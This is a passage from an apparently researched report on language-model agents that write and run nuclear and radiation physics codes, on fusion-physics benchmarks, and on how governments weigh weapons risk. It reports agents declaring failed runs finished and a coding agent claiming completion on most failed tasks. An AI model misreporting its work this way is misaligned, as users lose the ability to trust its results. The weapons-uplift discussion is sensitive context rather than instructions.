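The agency surveyed regulators, companies and research institutes in eight countries about how they reduced the user effect, and made 15 recommendations. Most concern people and organisations. New analysts should work beside experienced ones and practise on experiments with known results before they model a real plant. They should vary uncertain inputs to see which ones matter. A second engineer should check the file independently, and the team should record where every number came from. The agency thought a team needed a "critical mass" of analysts to share enough knowledge and question one another's work.

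Better software also helps. A program that prepares the input file can catch inconsistent dimensions, and a code can report whether mass and energy balance at the end. Later exercises showed, however, that a new generation of codes had not brought the drastic reduction in the user effect that engineers had expected. In 1998 the agency suggested an "intelligent post-processor" to warn and advise the user, an idea that developers of language models have since taken much further.

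The agency reported that training and checking programs had proved effective but gave no measurements from before and after, so its recommendations are best read as the shared experience of people who did this work professionally. They did not think a manual was enough. They wrote that a user could have one of these codes running in a few days and could build an unchecked model of a whole nuclear plant from the manuals in a few weeks, but they advised against doing so.

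### What public software leaves undone

Public software has narrowed the calculation gap most where Dobson and Selden had to depend on Livermore's staff. An outsider can now run a code repeatedly, change one input at a time to see how it behaves and, if the code is open source, read the equations in the program. Data are also easier to get, at least for neutronics, because RSICC distributes nuclear data alongside its codes. Fluid-flow codes depend on the properties of the flowing material, which engineers know very well for air and water under ordinary conditions but less well for many other materials and conditions.

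The centre also distributes results from benchmark experiments, so a student can check a shielding or reactor calculation against a real measurement. But these benchmarks can't replace test data from nuclear explosions.

The need for judgement has changed least. A public code gives beginners more chances to practise, but it also produces professional-looking output for people who do not understand its limits, which worried the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency as early as 1998. The teams in the agency's exercises had detailed specifications, and many of them worked for established institutions. Even so, they could see how far apart their answers were only because other teams had solved the same problem and somebody had measured the result. A team working alone cannot tell from its output where in that spread its answer would fall.

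## 2024 to 2026: language models that write, repair and run physics codes

Since 2024, researchers have gone well beyond the advisory program that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suggested and have built programs that do much of a code user's work. These programs rely on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce new text, including computer programs. A model can also write a physics code's input file, because that file is text.

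An agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and try again, so it can check whether its input file works, which a model that only produces text can't do. Suppose the hospital physicist with the concrete wall asks an agent for the X-ray dose in the corridor. The agent writes an input file from the physicist's description and starts the code. If the file contains a misspelt command, the code stops with an error message. The agent reads the message, corrects the line and runs the code again, perhaps many times, until the calculation finishes. It then reports the dose from the output.

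This works well for mistakes that produce an error message, but the mistyped concrete density and the missing cable duct would not produce one. An agent may make the rough estimate a careful physicist would make, but it can also finish the job without one.

### From templates to whole models

Ndum, Tao and colleagues (2024) at Texas A&M University built an early agent for Monte Carlo transport. *AutoFLUKA* connected OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 to FLUKA, the code that CERN distributes. The agent put new numbers into a valid template rather than writing input files from scratch, then ran FLUKA, converted the results and drew the graphs. A person still had to check the input file and judge whether the results were accurate.

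In one example from FLUKA's manual, a beam of protons strikes a metal target. The first run followed 3 million protons, took 35 seconds and gave an average statistical uncertainty of 43 per cent. The agent was told to get this below 10 per cent and reminded of the square-root rule, from which it calculated that it needed about 55 million protons. However, the 3 million had been split across five input files of 600,000 each, and the agent seems to have put 55 million in every file, or 275 million altogether. The second run took an hour and 16 minutes. Ndum and colleagues describe the agent's update as correct, and it did no harm, since it only made the result more accurate than required. The larger number was valid input, so FLUKA would not have reported an error.

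Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSAM*, took on the harder job of building models for SAM, an Argonne National Laboratory code that simulates coolant flow through the pipes, pumps and heat exchangers of advanced reactors. An analyst may spend days or weeks collecting the numbers for a model from reports, drawings and spreadsheets. AutoSAM collected them itself and produced working models in four cases, the largest being the main cooling loop of the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment. In the two cases that used documents, it found 45 of 51 expected items in the text and all 37 in the diagrams. It also labelled the values it had assumed. Users still had to run SAM themselves and report any errors to AutoSAM, so this version was not quite an agent in the sense used here.

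Abulawi and colleagues do not name the language model. They judged the results by whether the coolant behaved as expected, and it did, getting hotter in the core and cooler in the heat exchanger. This is a lenient test, because a loop with one pipe of the wrong length would probably pass it.

By October 2026, the review *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) had reported agents that prepare, run and process Monte Carlo calculations for reactors, shielding and medical physics. Such demonstrations show that a tool can work, but researchers need a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, to measure how often it does.

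### PHITSBench

*PHITSBench* (Ji and Boriskina, July 2026) is such a benchmark. It has 282 tasks and uses PHITS, a Monte Carlo code from Japan for work on shielding, proton therapy and radiation in space.

In 65 of the tasks, the model had to edit a working input file, for example by changing a beam's energy or replacing a material. In 131, it had to repair a file in which the researchers had planted a single fault, and it was given the code's error message. In the other 86, it received only a description in ordinary English and had to write the whole file.

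Ji and Boriskina scored each file by running it and comparing the output with a reference calculation. For the simulations written from scratch, half the score was for running without an error and half was for agreement with the reference. A file needed at least 0.95 out of 1 to count as a success, so one that ran also had to earn at least 90% of the marks for agreement. All the tests used one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

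| Set-up | Edits (of 65) | Repairs (of 131) | From scratch (of 86) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added material | 62 | 92 | 0 | $0.01 |
| PHITS manual | 60 | 110 | 28 | $0.18 |
| Manual and catalogue of input rules | 62 | 116 | 49 | $0.20 |
| The researchers' own agent | not tested | not tested | 57 | $0.13 |
| Codex CLI, OpenAI's general coding agent | not tested | not tested | 63 | $0.82 |

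Without help, the model could reliably edit a working file but could not write one. Its attempts resembled PHITS input, but typically left out keywords or described the geometry in a form the code couldn't read. Little PHITS documentation is widely available on the web, so the model had probably seen little of it in training. Giving the model the manual raised the number of successes from 0 to 28. A catalogue of the code's input rules, checked and corrected by a specialist, raised it to 49. Letting the model reason for longer with the same material raised it only to 52.

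GPT-5.4's main gap was therefore knowledge of one program's input language. New human users lack that knowledge too, and people can write it down, unlike the tacit knowledge that weapon designers described to MacKenzie and Spinardi.

Both agents had the manual and the catalogue, and could also run PHITS and correct their files. This raised the successes to 57 and 63 out of 86 tasks. The difference between the agents means little, because each attempted each task once, and the formula used earlier for leaks through a shield gives a typical scatter of about four tasks at a success rate of about 70 per cent. Codex also had no limit on its attempts, while the researchers' own agent could make at most five repairs.

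By an estimate from OpenAI's list prices, Codex's 86 simulations cost about $71, or $1.12 per success, and the other agent's cost about $11, or 20 cents per success. Both sums are trivial next to an analyst's salary. Finding which 23 of Codex's 86 answers are wrong would cost more, because outside a benchmark there are no reference calculations to check them against.

The repair tasks are also easier than they sound, because each file had only one fault and PHITS had already reported it. None of the tasks involves a file that runs normally but gives a wrong answer, the kind of fault users most need help with.

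### Runs that finish with the wrong answer

Ji and Boriskina examined all 29 of their agent's failures on the from-scratch simulations. In 25 of them, PHITS had run without an error. The most common cause, in 19 cases, was a mistake in the part of the input file that specifies the output, meaning what the code should count, where, and in what units.

In one task, the agent had to calculate the number of particles per unit of energy, but its file gave the number in each energy band. If the bands were 5 MeV wide, every figure would be five times too high. Another task was to find where particles ionise or excite atoms. The agent chose the right kind of output but left out one setting, so PHITS used its default and counted nuclear reactions instead. In a third, the agent calculated radiation dose instead of a related quantity used in studies of cell damage.

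Ji and Boriskina attribute these failures to a lack of "domain judgment". That term seems slightly too strong for the three examples. Each request named the required quantity, so the agent only had to translate the request correctly, not judge what mattered. Better reference material or a better model might well fix many such errors.

The agent's ability to run the code changed the kind of failure more than the number. With a single attempt and the same reference material, GPT-5.4 had failed 37 times, with 23 files that did not run and 14 that ran but missed the required result. The agent failed 29 times, with 4 files that did not run and 25 that ran but missed the result. Among files that ran, 49 of 63 were right with the single attempt and 57 of 82 with the agent. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that a completed run became better evidence of a correct answer.

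Repairs can also introduce errors. Four of the agent's 29 failures were tasks that the single attempt had solved. In these cases, the agent had reacted to an unrelated warning by changing a part of the file that was already right. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026), a paper on simulations that combine several kinds of physics, lists the same problem and also warns that a simulation can complete with undetected errors in its set-up.

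### The lead shield

PHITSBench compares one PHITS calculation with another, so a good score mainly shows that the agent rebuilt somebody else's model. Ji and Boriskina therefore gave Codex four textbook problems outside the benchmark and compared its answers with standard reference data.

Three of the results were good. For a proton beam in water, the dose peaked at a depth of 15.65 cm, just short of the tabulated range of 15.77 cm, as it should. Fast electrons in water travelled 4.91 cm, compared with a reference value of 4.90 cm. A simulated detector registered the gamma rays from caesium-137 at 0.661 MeV, compared with a reference value of 0.662 MeV.

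The fourth problem was a narrow beam of gamma rays passing through lead. The fraction that crosses a thickness $x$ without a collision is

$$f = e^{-\mu x}$$

where $\mu$ is the attenuation coefficient of lead for gamma rays of that energy. The reference value is 1.25 per centimetre. Codex obtained 1.07, which is 14 per cent too low.

The transport calculation itself was sound. Codex had taken the coefficient from an output that counted every photon in the lead, including those that had already scattered. (A photon is a single particle of light or gamma radiation.) In the definition of $\mu$, a photon that scatters has left the beam. Counting it anyway makes the lead appear to stop less than it does, and the error grows with the thickness:

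| Thickness of lead | Uncollided photons per million, $\mu = 1.25$ | The same, $\mu = 1.07$ | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 287,000 | 343,000 | 1.2 times |
| 5 cm | 1,930 | 4,750 | 2.5 times |
| 10 cm | 3.7 | 23 | 6 times |

Codex had calculated a real quantity, but a different one from that in the reference table. An engineer who used Codex's lower coefficient to size a shield for a narrow beam would make it about 17 per cent too thick, so in this case the mistake errs on the side of safety. A calculation of the dose behind a wide shield has to include scattered photons, because they harm people too.

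The statistical error in the lead calculation was about 0.1 per cent, so a user who looked only at that figure would have thought the answer was excellent. The researchers noticed the problem because physicists had measured and tabulated the attenuation of lead long ago.

### One request, ten runs

The developers of PHITS have since made their code easier for agents to use. Version 3.37, released on 1 September 2026, includes reference material and working rules written for agents. In *Toward AI-Agent-Driven Particle Transport Simulations*, Sato, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) tested these on five tasks. They gave each task to agents ten times, in the same words, using GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 from OpenAI and Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Each task named an existing example as a starting point.

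The results are impressive as software work. Two of the tasks required the agent to add new functions to PHITS and rebuild the program, and all ten runs succeeded on both. According to Sato and colleagues, one of these tasks, which estimates damage to DNA, would previously have been feasible only for advanced users. The agents finished it in 5 to 20 minutes.

The answers were less uniform. The developers marked ten of the 50 as different from the rest. Two of these differences were harmless. One agent had measured the same shield from a different starting point, and another's answer changed because rebuilding the program altered the last digit of a number. The other eight came from choices that changed the result.

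In one task the agent had to find how thick a plastic shield must be to reduce the radiation from a small neutron source to a given level. Eight runs gave 29 cm and two gave 26 cm. The two lower answers left out the dose from gamma rays, which hydrogen in the plastic emits when it absorbs neutrons. One run counted only the neutron dose, and the other didn't simulate gamma rays at all. A 26 cm shield would have let through more radiation than planned.

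Another task was to estimate how often a particle detector inside an aluminium shell would respond to cosmic rays. Eight of the ten runs gave between 23 and 27 counts per second. The other two gave about 8, because the agents had placed the radiation source exactly on the surface of the shell, where PHITS can misidentify the region a particle starts in. The agents had access to the manual, which warns against this, but neither found the warning.

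Every run finished normally and met the required statistical accuracy where the task set one. Sato and colleagues found the differences by comparing the ten runs and rereading the files, and they write that none of the checks the agents applied could have revealed them. This resembles the user effect among reactor engineers, except that here the agent makes the choices.

Repeating a calculation is an easy way to look for such errors, but wrong results can agree. The two faulty detector runs gave 7.98 and 8.56 counts per second, and a user who had seen only those two would have thought they confirmed each other. The two faulty shield runs gave exactly the same result, even though they had made different mistakes.

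Some of the spread came from the requests. A training exercise with a snowman asked for a "more realistic" figure and then for the proton energy that would deposit the most in a target inside it. The answers ranged from 122 to 380 MeV because each agent built a different snowman. Sato and colleagues rightly don't count this as a failure, though it shows the risk of vague requests. They also say they did not design the trial as a systematic comparison, so the eight divergent answers in 50 should not be used as an error rate for agents in general. They had refined their instructions over several attempts beforehand, so their results were probably better than a newcomer would get.

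### Newer models

GPT-5.4 was already old when PHITSBench appeared. According to the release dates in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a paper about coding agents, Anthropic alone released Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 between 28 May and 22 September 2026. Most studies of physics codes leave out some of the strongest models, either because they came out later or because the researchers chose cheaper ones.

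| Study | Models tested | Some later or stronger models not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ndum and colleagues, October 2024 | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 | All the models below |
| Ji and Boriskina, July 2026 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra |
| Sato and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5.5 |
| Ding and Do (2026), in *NeutronGym*, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and four others | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5.5 |
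| Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, November 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5.5 |

PHITSBench's scores therefore probably underestimate what the best models could do by December 2026. The newer models do very well on well-specified programming tasks. *GPUPhysBench* (2026) tested whether agents could write their own physics simulation programs for graphics processors. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, wrote correct programs for all 50 tasks, although experts' programs generally ran faster. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote correct programs for 86 per cent of the tasks.

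Agents still have trouble running software written by others. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) tests agents that operate scientific programs through a computer's screen. On its fluid-flow tasks, four of the strongest models (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5) failed eight times in total, each time after the flow code had run on both required grids. Across all the models, agents declared 18 failed runs finished without detecting a wrong setting or a damaged output file. They had checked that the files had the right number of rows and the right shape, which can reveal a missing file but not a wrong number.

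An agent's report that it has finished a task is also poor evidence that it has. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) set 97 multi-stage scientific tasks, and the best combinations of model and agent completed only 20.6 per cent of them. In about three quarters of its failed runs, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still reported that it had finished.

Ding and Do, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, tested whether seven models could rebuild published instruments for neutron scattering, a technique for studying the structure of materials. Claude Sonnet 5, the best of the seven, rebuilt 7 of 16 from a specification. With so few tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from 23 to 67 per cent. None of the models reached the target in the one scored task that asked for an improved instrument. When the layout was fixed and the model only had to choose the numbers, frontier models solved 98 or 99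 per cent of the cases in one group of tasks, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in assembling the instrument correctly.

The benefit that checking can bring is clearest in the study of urban wind. Qu and colleagues gave an agent 30 tasks with OpenFOAM, the open-source flow code. Complete files and records could earn at most 60 points out of 100. The agent scored at least 60 on 28 tasks but earned credit for its numerical results on only six. When the researchers added a program that checked the agent's settings and results as it worked, the same model earned credit for its numerical results on 17 tasks and needed about a fifth fewer steps.

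Part of the original shortfall came from poor record-keeping rather than bad physics. In one task, the agent solved all three cases but left some of the raw data out of its list of evidence, so nobody could recompute its result. The extra checks also found physical mistakes. The same task passed the automatic checks, but a second review found that the heat flow at the ground did not match the instructions. The agent corrected it and reran all three cases. Even with the checks, the agent earned no credit for its numbers on 13 of the 30 tasks. Judging by its result in *GPUPhysBench*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is weaker than the best models, so a stronger model might do better.

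A checker needs reference answers to check against, however. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which covers structural engineering calculations, found that a separate testing agent could expose numerical errors and guide corrections, but it also stresses the need for independently justified numerical checks from outside the agent. The researchers in these studies had reference answers. Qu and colleagues made theirs with OpenFOAM itself, so even a perfect score would not show that the simulated wind matched the wind in a real street.

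### Livermore's fusion assistant

The agents described so far used codes that outsiders can obtain. In October 2025, a team led by Livermore, with members from Los Alamos and Sandia, reported agents that ran one of Livermore's own codes (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*). The team used them for fusion research, in which powerful lasers compress a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel. The agents ran on El Capitan, one of the fastest supercomputers in the world, according to *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design* (Buntz, 2025).

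The agents took a goal in ordinary English, ran simulations, studied the results and proposed new designs. Their designs reached ignition in simulation, meaning that the simulated fuel passed the threshold for a self-sustaining burn. By the ninth round, every design they proposed passed that threshold.

The experts had already written the code, set up a working model of a capsule, decided which quantities the agents could vary and how far, and supplied the criterion for ignition. They also restricted each agent to a limited set of tools, because they found this more reliable than letting it write and run code freely. The remaining search was useful, but Shachar and colleagues acknowledge that a traditional optimisation program would also have succeeded. They think the agents are attractive mainly because people can state goals in plain language, follow the reasoning and step in with advice.

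Livermore had also achieved ignition in experiments before this work, so its scientists already knew that such designs exist. The result is good evidence that agents can operate a specialist code for the people who built it, but almost no evidence of what the agents could do for someone who lacked the code, the starting model or the experts.

Nobody has reported building and firing one of the agents' designs. Shachar and colleagues write that applying the method to real experiments would require calibrating against experimental data, estimating the uncertainty, accounting for differences between the model and reality, and validating against measurements. Livermore can do this because it runs the National Ignition Facility, the laser laboratory where the earlier experiments took place.

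## 2025 to 2026: can models supply the physicist's judgement?

Livermore's experts made the most important choices before their fusion agents ran any simulations. Such choices depend on judgement, which for a calculation means choosing a suitable physical model, seeing which of its assumptions fail, and recognising when a plausible answer is wrong.

Suppose a skydiver wants to know how fast she will be falling two seconds after she jumps, and after 20 seconds. The simplest model ignores the air, so her speed grows by 9.8 metres per second every second. After two seconds this gives 19.6 m/s, about 4 per cent too high for a typical skydiver. After 20 seconds it gives 196 m/s, but by then air resistance balances her weight and she is falling at a steady speed of about 55 m/s. The arithmetic is right both times. A physicist would realise that the air matters more as she speeds up, and anyone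 who knows that skydivers fall at about 55 m/s would be suspicious of 196 m/s. Someone who knew neither would have no reason to doubt the answer.

Weapon designers described much of their judgement as tacit knowledge, which a language model may lack because it learns mostly from text. However, physicists have also written a great deal about where their physical models fail (introductory courses cover the errors caused by ignoring air resistance, for example), so experiments are needed to measure how large the gap is.

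### The Los Alamos fusion questions

In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues from Los Alamos and the chip company NVIDIA tested language models with 250 questions on laser fusion and the physics behind it. Two fusion researchers independently checked each question and its answer. One question is multiple-choice, and the rest require an explanation, a calculation, a derivation or an equation. One of the easier questions is how much stronger the electrical force between two protons is than the gravitational force. A smaller, older model gave an answer eleven powers of ten too large.

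Twenty-two models answered every question three times, without access to the internet or the literature. Three models then marked the answers without knowing which model had written them. For a numerical question, the value was worth 55 of the 100 marks, and the rest were for units, method and stating the assumptions. If at least two judges found a critical error, such as a wrong equation or unit, the answer could score no more than 40.

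| Model | Overall | Qualitative reasoning | Derivations | Stating equations | Numerical calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.2 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 73.0 | 58.9 |
| Inkling Small | 65.9 | 64.4 | 74.6 | 72.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 55.3 |
| Nemotron Ultra | 58.3 | 59.2 | 61.2 | 64.9 | 48.5 |

These scores are average marks, not percentages of correct answers. All the models did worst on the numerical questions, where the judges found critical errors in 58 to 71 per cent of each model's answers. The cap on marks for such answers explains much of the low score. A model with critical errors in 58 per cent of its answers cannot average more than about 65, even if its other answers are perfect.

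An error rate above one half is alarming in a scientific assistant, but it does not measure judgement alone. The published rate counts both unit mistakes and wrong choices of equation as critical errors, although a simple program can catch unit mistakes much more easily.

There is also some doubt about the judges. Two of the three, GPT-5.4 and Nemotron Ultra, were also among the models tested, but neither came first, and all three judges ranked the same three models at the top in the same order. The researchers checked 30 of the judges' decisions, covering ten questions, and agreed with every one, but this was a small sample. A larger check would surely have found mistakes, because any two judges disagreed about critical errors in 12 to 18 per cent of cases, and at least one must have been wrong each time.

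Radha and colleagues also tested whether the models' problem was a lack of facts, by giving two of them material from the scientific literature. Gemma 4, a smaller model, improved from 34.7 to 48.5 with one search system and 49.4 with another. GPT-5.4 improved from 63.2 to 63.9 or 64.5, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 had gained a great deal from the manual on PHITSBench because it did not know the rules of an obscure input language. On the fusion questions, its errors seem to come more from using facts badly than from lacking them.

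Extra training on the fusion literature also had limits. It raised one mid-sized model's score by 18.4 points on qualitative questions but only 4.4 on numerical ones, and the model did worse than before on 53 of the 250 questions.

### Two stress tests

The researchers added two longer problems, because short questions cover little of what a fusion scientist does. In one, a fluid mechanics problem, a simple theory works at an early time but fails by a later one, as in the skydiver's fall. None of the four leading models calculated the later value correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 and Inkling Small warned that the simple theory no longer held, while GPT-5.4 and Nemotron Ultra applied it to both times without comment. The warning is valuable even without the right number, because a user who reads it knows not to rely on the result.

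GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, got further but needed help. With extra documents, it discussed the limits of the theory better but still did not find the answer. It reached an acceptable solution after follow-up questions, and also when the researchers reworded the problem to mention that the behaviour changes, which was the insight the problem was meant to test. But the original problem was a little unfair, because the reference solution depends on an unstated assumption and the researchers accept two ways of calculating the later value.

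In the other stress test, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a long study of an alternative fuel for fusion power, and did it well. It combined equations from several sources, wrote and ran a program, and compared one of its results with a published graph; they differed by at most 2.44 per cent. It also pointed out that a formula in its sources did not apply under the problem's conditions, made a rough correction, and named an effect that it had left out. Recognising that a formula doesn't apply is a large part of a physicist's judgement. Fusion scientists who read the whole output found the results consistent with the assumptions, but the document was so dense that it was hard to interpret, and they thought it critical that scientists assess such work.

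Radha and colleagues conclude that people need expertise in the subject to use language models effectively for science. This is plausible, and they had just spent a long time reading the models' answers. But nobody without expertise took part, so they could not measure how much worse a non-expert would have done. The scientists also wrote the request for the long study themselves, and they knew what a good answer would contain. They showed only that models that answer many questions well still make serious errors, and that experts can find those errors.

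### Newer models and work that is hard to check

The benchmark probably understates what models could do by the end of 2026. It tested them from memory, which is not how most scientists work, but giving GPT-5.4 the literature had only a small effect, which suggests that this handicap mattered little. Being able to write and run programs probably matters more, as it did in the long study. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Radha and colleagues discuss only in the stress tests, is also stronger than GPT-5.4, and GPT-6 Astra is stronger still.

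METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this improvement with a measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the time horizon on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, now doubles about every 3.6 months, and the best models can finish tasks that would take a person several days.

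At that rate the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, so a six-month-old model has roughly a third of the current time horizon. Most studies of physics codes test models at least that old. The rate seems reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The time horizons were much less certain, and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

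The trend applies less clearly to judgement. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had recently sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that progress in other work may not have sped up as much.

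METR's update included a few tasks that need judgement, and the models did worse on them. One task was to design new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal writes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". There are too few tasks to tell how fast this ability is improving. That same week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the real work its employees give them than on METR's original tasks.

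A program can check parts of a physics calculation, such as whether an input file runs and whether the calculated dose behind a wall matches a measured one. In fields with plenty of measurements, a model could in principle practise on them and might gain some of the skill that people find hard to write down. Young weapon designers learned partly by comparing predictions with tests. Many shielding and reactor measurements are public, but an outsider has no test data from nuclear explosions for a model to practise on.

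### Nuclear engineering examinations

Two other studies tested the models on nuclear engineering. In *NuclearQAv2*, Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues (2026), also at Los Alamos, gave nine models 1,239 questions from a standard textbook. Of these, 750 were yes-or-no questions, 206 needed a number and 283 needed a short phrase. One question asks for the name of nuclei with the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons (isotopes).

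GPT-5.4 correctly answered 80 per cent of the yes-or-no questions, 72 per cent of the numerical ones and 81 per cent of those requiring a short phrase. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, did best on the numerical questions, with 79 per cent. A numerical answer counted as correct if it was within 15 per cent of the reference value.

Yuchi and colleagues conclude that models are generally good at facts but considerably worse at calculation. For the leading models, the figures support this less than they seem to, because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right. A model that could answer 60 per cent of them correctly and guessed the rest would score 80 per cent. Guessing a number to within 15 per cent is much harder, so GPT-5.4's 72 per cent on the calculations is arguably the better result.

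The highest achievable score on the yes-or-no questions may also be below 100 per cent, because some of the reference answers could be wrong or ambiguous. The researchers screened the questions by hand, but an older language model wrote some of them, and the four best models, from two different companies, all scored between 79 and 80 per cent.

Until 2021, candidates for an American reactor operator's licence had to score at least 80 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in engineering fundamentals. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) gave 14 of these exams to a version of Gemma 4 small enough to run on one workstation. It answered 52 per cent of the questions correctly and passed none of the exams. With reference handbooks, it scored between 62 and 65 per cent but still passed none. After further training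 on the exam's own question bank, and with the handbooks, it averaged 79.8 per cent and passed eight exams, about as many as one would expect from a candidate whose true level was exactly the pass mark.

The researchers removed every training question whose wording matched a test question. But the examiners had written some test questions by modifying old ones, so a few similar questions probably remained in the training material. The researchers tested none of the strongest models because they wanted to find out what a power company could run on its own equipment. The study is therefore better evidence that a small model can learn a syllabus than of how much the best models know.

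Besides passing this paper, candidates for a licence had to take a written examination about their own plant and an operating test. The regulator evidently thought that knowing the fundamentals was different from being able to run a reactor, and these tests differ from a physicist's daily work in a similar way.

Whoever writes a test question has already done much of the physicist's job. They have chosen which quantity to find, usually supplied the relevant numbers, and know that there is an answer. The hospital physicist with the concrete wall has to discover that the wall contains a cable duct. An exam question about concrete would not test that unless it mentioned the duct.

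Short questions also don't show how errors build up in a long piece of work. If a model gets each of a study's ten modelling choices right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all ten right in only about 60 per cent of studies. It might do better if later results helped it find and correct earlier mistakes, or worse if each mistake made the next more likely.

### Novices and experts with the same tool

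A model that makes errors can still be useful, but how useful depends on the user. Uplift is how much a tool adds to what a person could achieve without it. There are reasonable arguments for expecting novices to get more uplift than experts, and for expecting them to get less.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of shielding problem correctly 70 per cent of the time. A novice who would succeed alone 5 per cent of the time can gain 65 percentage points by copying the model's answers, but cannot tell which 30 per cent of them are wrong. An expert who already succeeds 90 per cent of the time can gain at most ten points, though the model may save a week of work.

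On a harder problem the expert may gain more. Suppose the model is right only 20 per cent of the time, and an expert working alone would succeed 30 per cent of the time. The novice who copies an answer succeeds 20 per cent of the time at best. The expert can ask ten times and keep an answer that stands up to examination. If the attempts are independent and the expert always recognises a correct one, the chance of success is

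$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

or 89 per cent. Real experts are not that perceptive, and a model's errors are rarely independent, but the example shows how much the ability to recognise a right answer can add to an unreliable tool. The novice could also ask ten times and choose the most common answer. That works only when the wrong answers differ from one another, and the two faulty shield calculations that Sato and colleagues found did not.

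The evidence on whether expertise helps people use a model is mixed, and little of it concerns simulation. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), a paper on data science, cites a study of agent-based modelling, in which a program simulates many interacting individuals. Experts in that study could benefit more than novices because they were better at dividing up the task and evaluating the model's output. The paper also describes less experienced users who kept rewording their requests without getting closer to a solution. Among the other studies it cites, some found that programming experience helped people use a model, some found no significant difference, and some found that the model made experts perform worse.

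Novices may also complete the work without learning to judge it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, describes a trial with 69 novice programmers aged 10 to 17. Over ten sessions, those who could use Codex, then OpenAI's code-writing model, did better on their exercises by 1.67 standard deviations, enough to put an average learner with Codex ahead of about 95 per cent of those without it. On a test immediately afterwards, without Codex, the two groups scored about the same, 61.3 per cent for the Codex group and 62.9 per cent for the other. A week later, the Codex group was marginally better at modifying code.

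The trial shows that a tool can greatly improve what people produce while hardly changing what they can do alone. Its subjects were children learning Python with a model from several years ago, which is very different from engineers using a physics code. Someone who will always have the model may not need the skill, provided that the model is reliable or that something else will reveal its errors. Failed tests often reveal errors in programming, but the user's judgement may be the only check on a physics calculation when there are no measurements to compare it with.

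No published controlled study seems to have compared novices using physics codes with and without a language model. The studies of agents measure what a model can do when a specialist sets the task and marks the result.

A civil version would not be difficult to run. Researchers could ask engineering graduates who had never used a transport code to calculate the dose outside several real treatment rooms, and let a randomly chosen half use a model. If the model raised the success rate from 20 to 50 per cent, about 40 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. Repeating the trial with experienced physicists would show whether they or the graduates gained more from the model. Before revealing the measured dose, the researchers would also need to ask each person how far they trusted their answer.

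## 2025 to 2026: how analysts, companies and governments weigh the risk

Companies and governments have had to decide how to handle nuclear risk without evidence from a controlled trial like the one described above. Their advisers disagree about what language models could add to a weapons programme, partly because the advisers are considering different programmes.

### Material as the main barrier

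Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which no software can supply. Making either takes large industrial plants, and most existing stocks are in buildings with armed guards and fortified barriers. A better calculation is of no practical use to someone without the material.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, written for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research and training organisation, Lackner and Kara (2025) focus mainly on terrorists and other non-state groups. They think such a group probably couldn't build a modern weapon but might be able to build a crude device from information that is already public. If so, the group's obstacle is a lack of nuclear material, and an AI model that explains the physics more clearly adds little.

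The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced AI models, reaches the same conclusion in its *Research Update* (2026). It calls access to material the "principal bottleneck" and suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may be more useful than concentrating on what the models can do.

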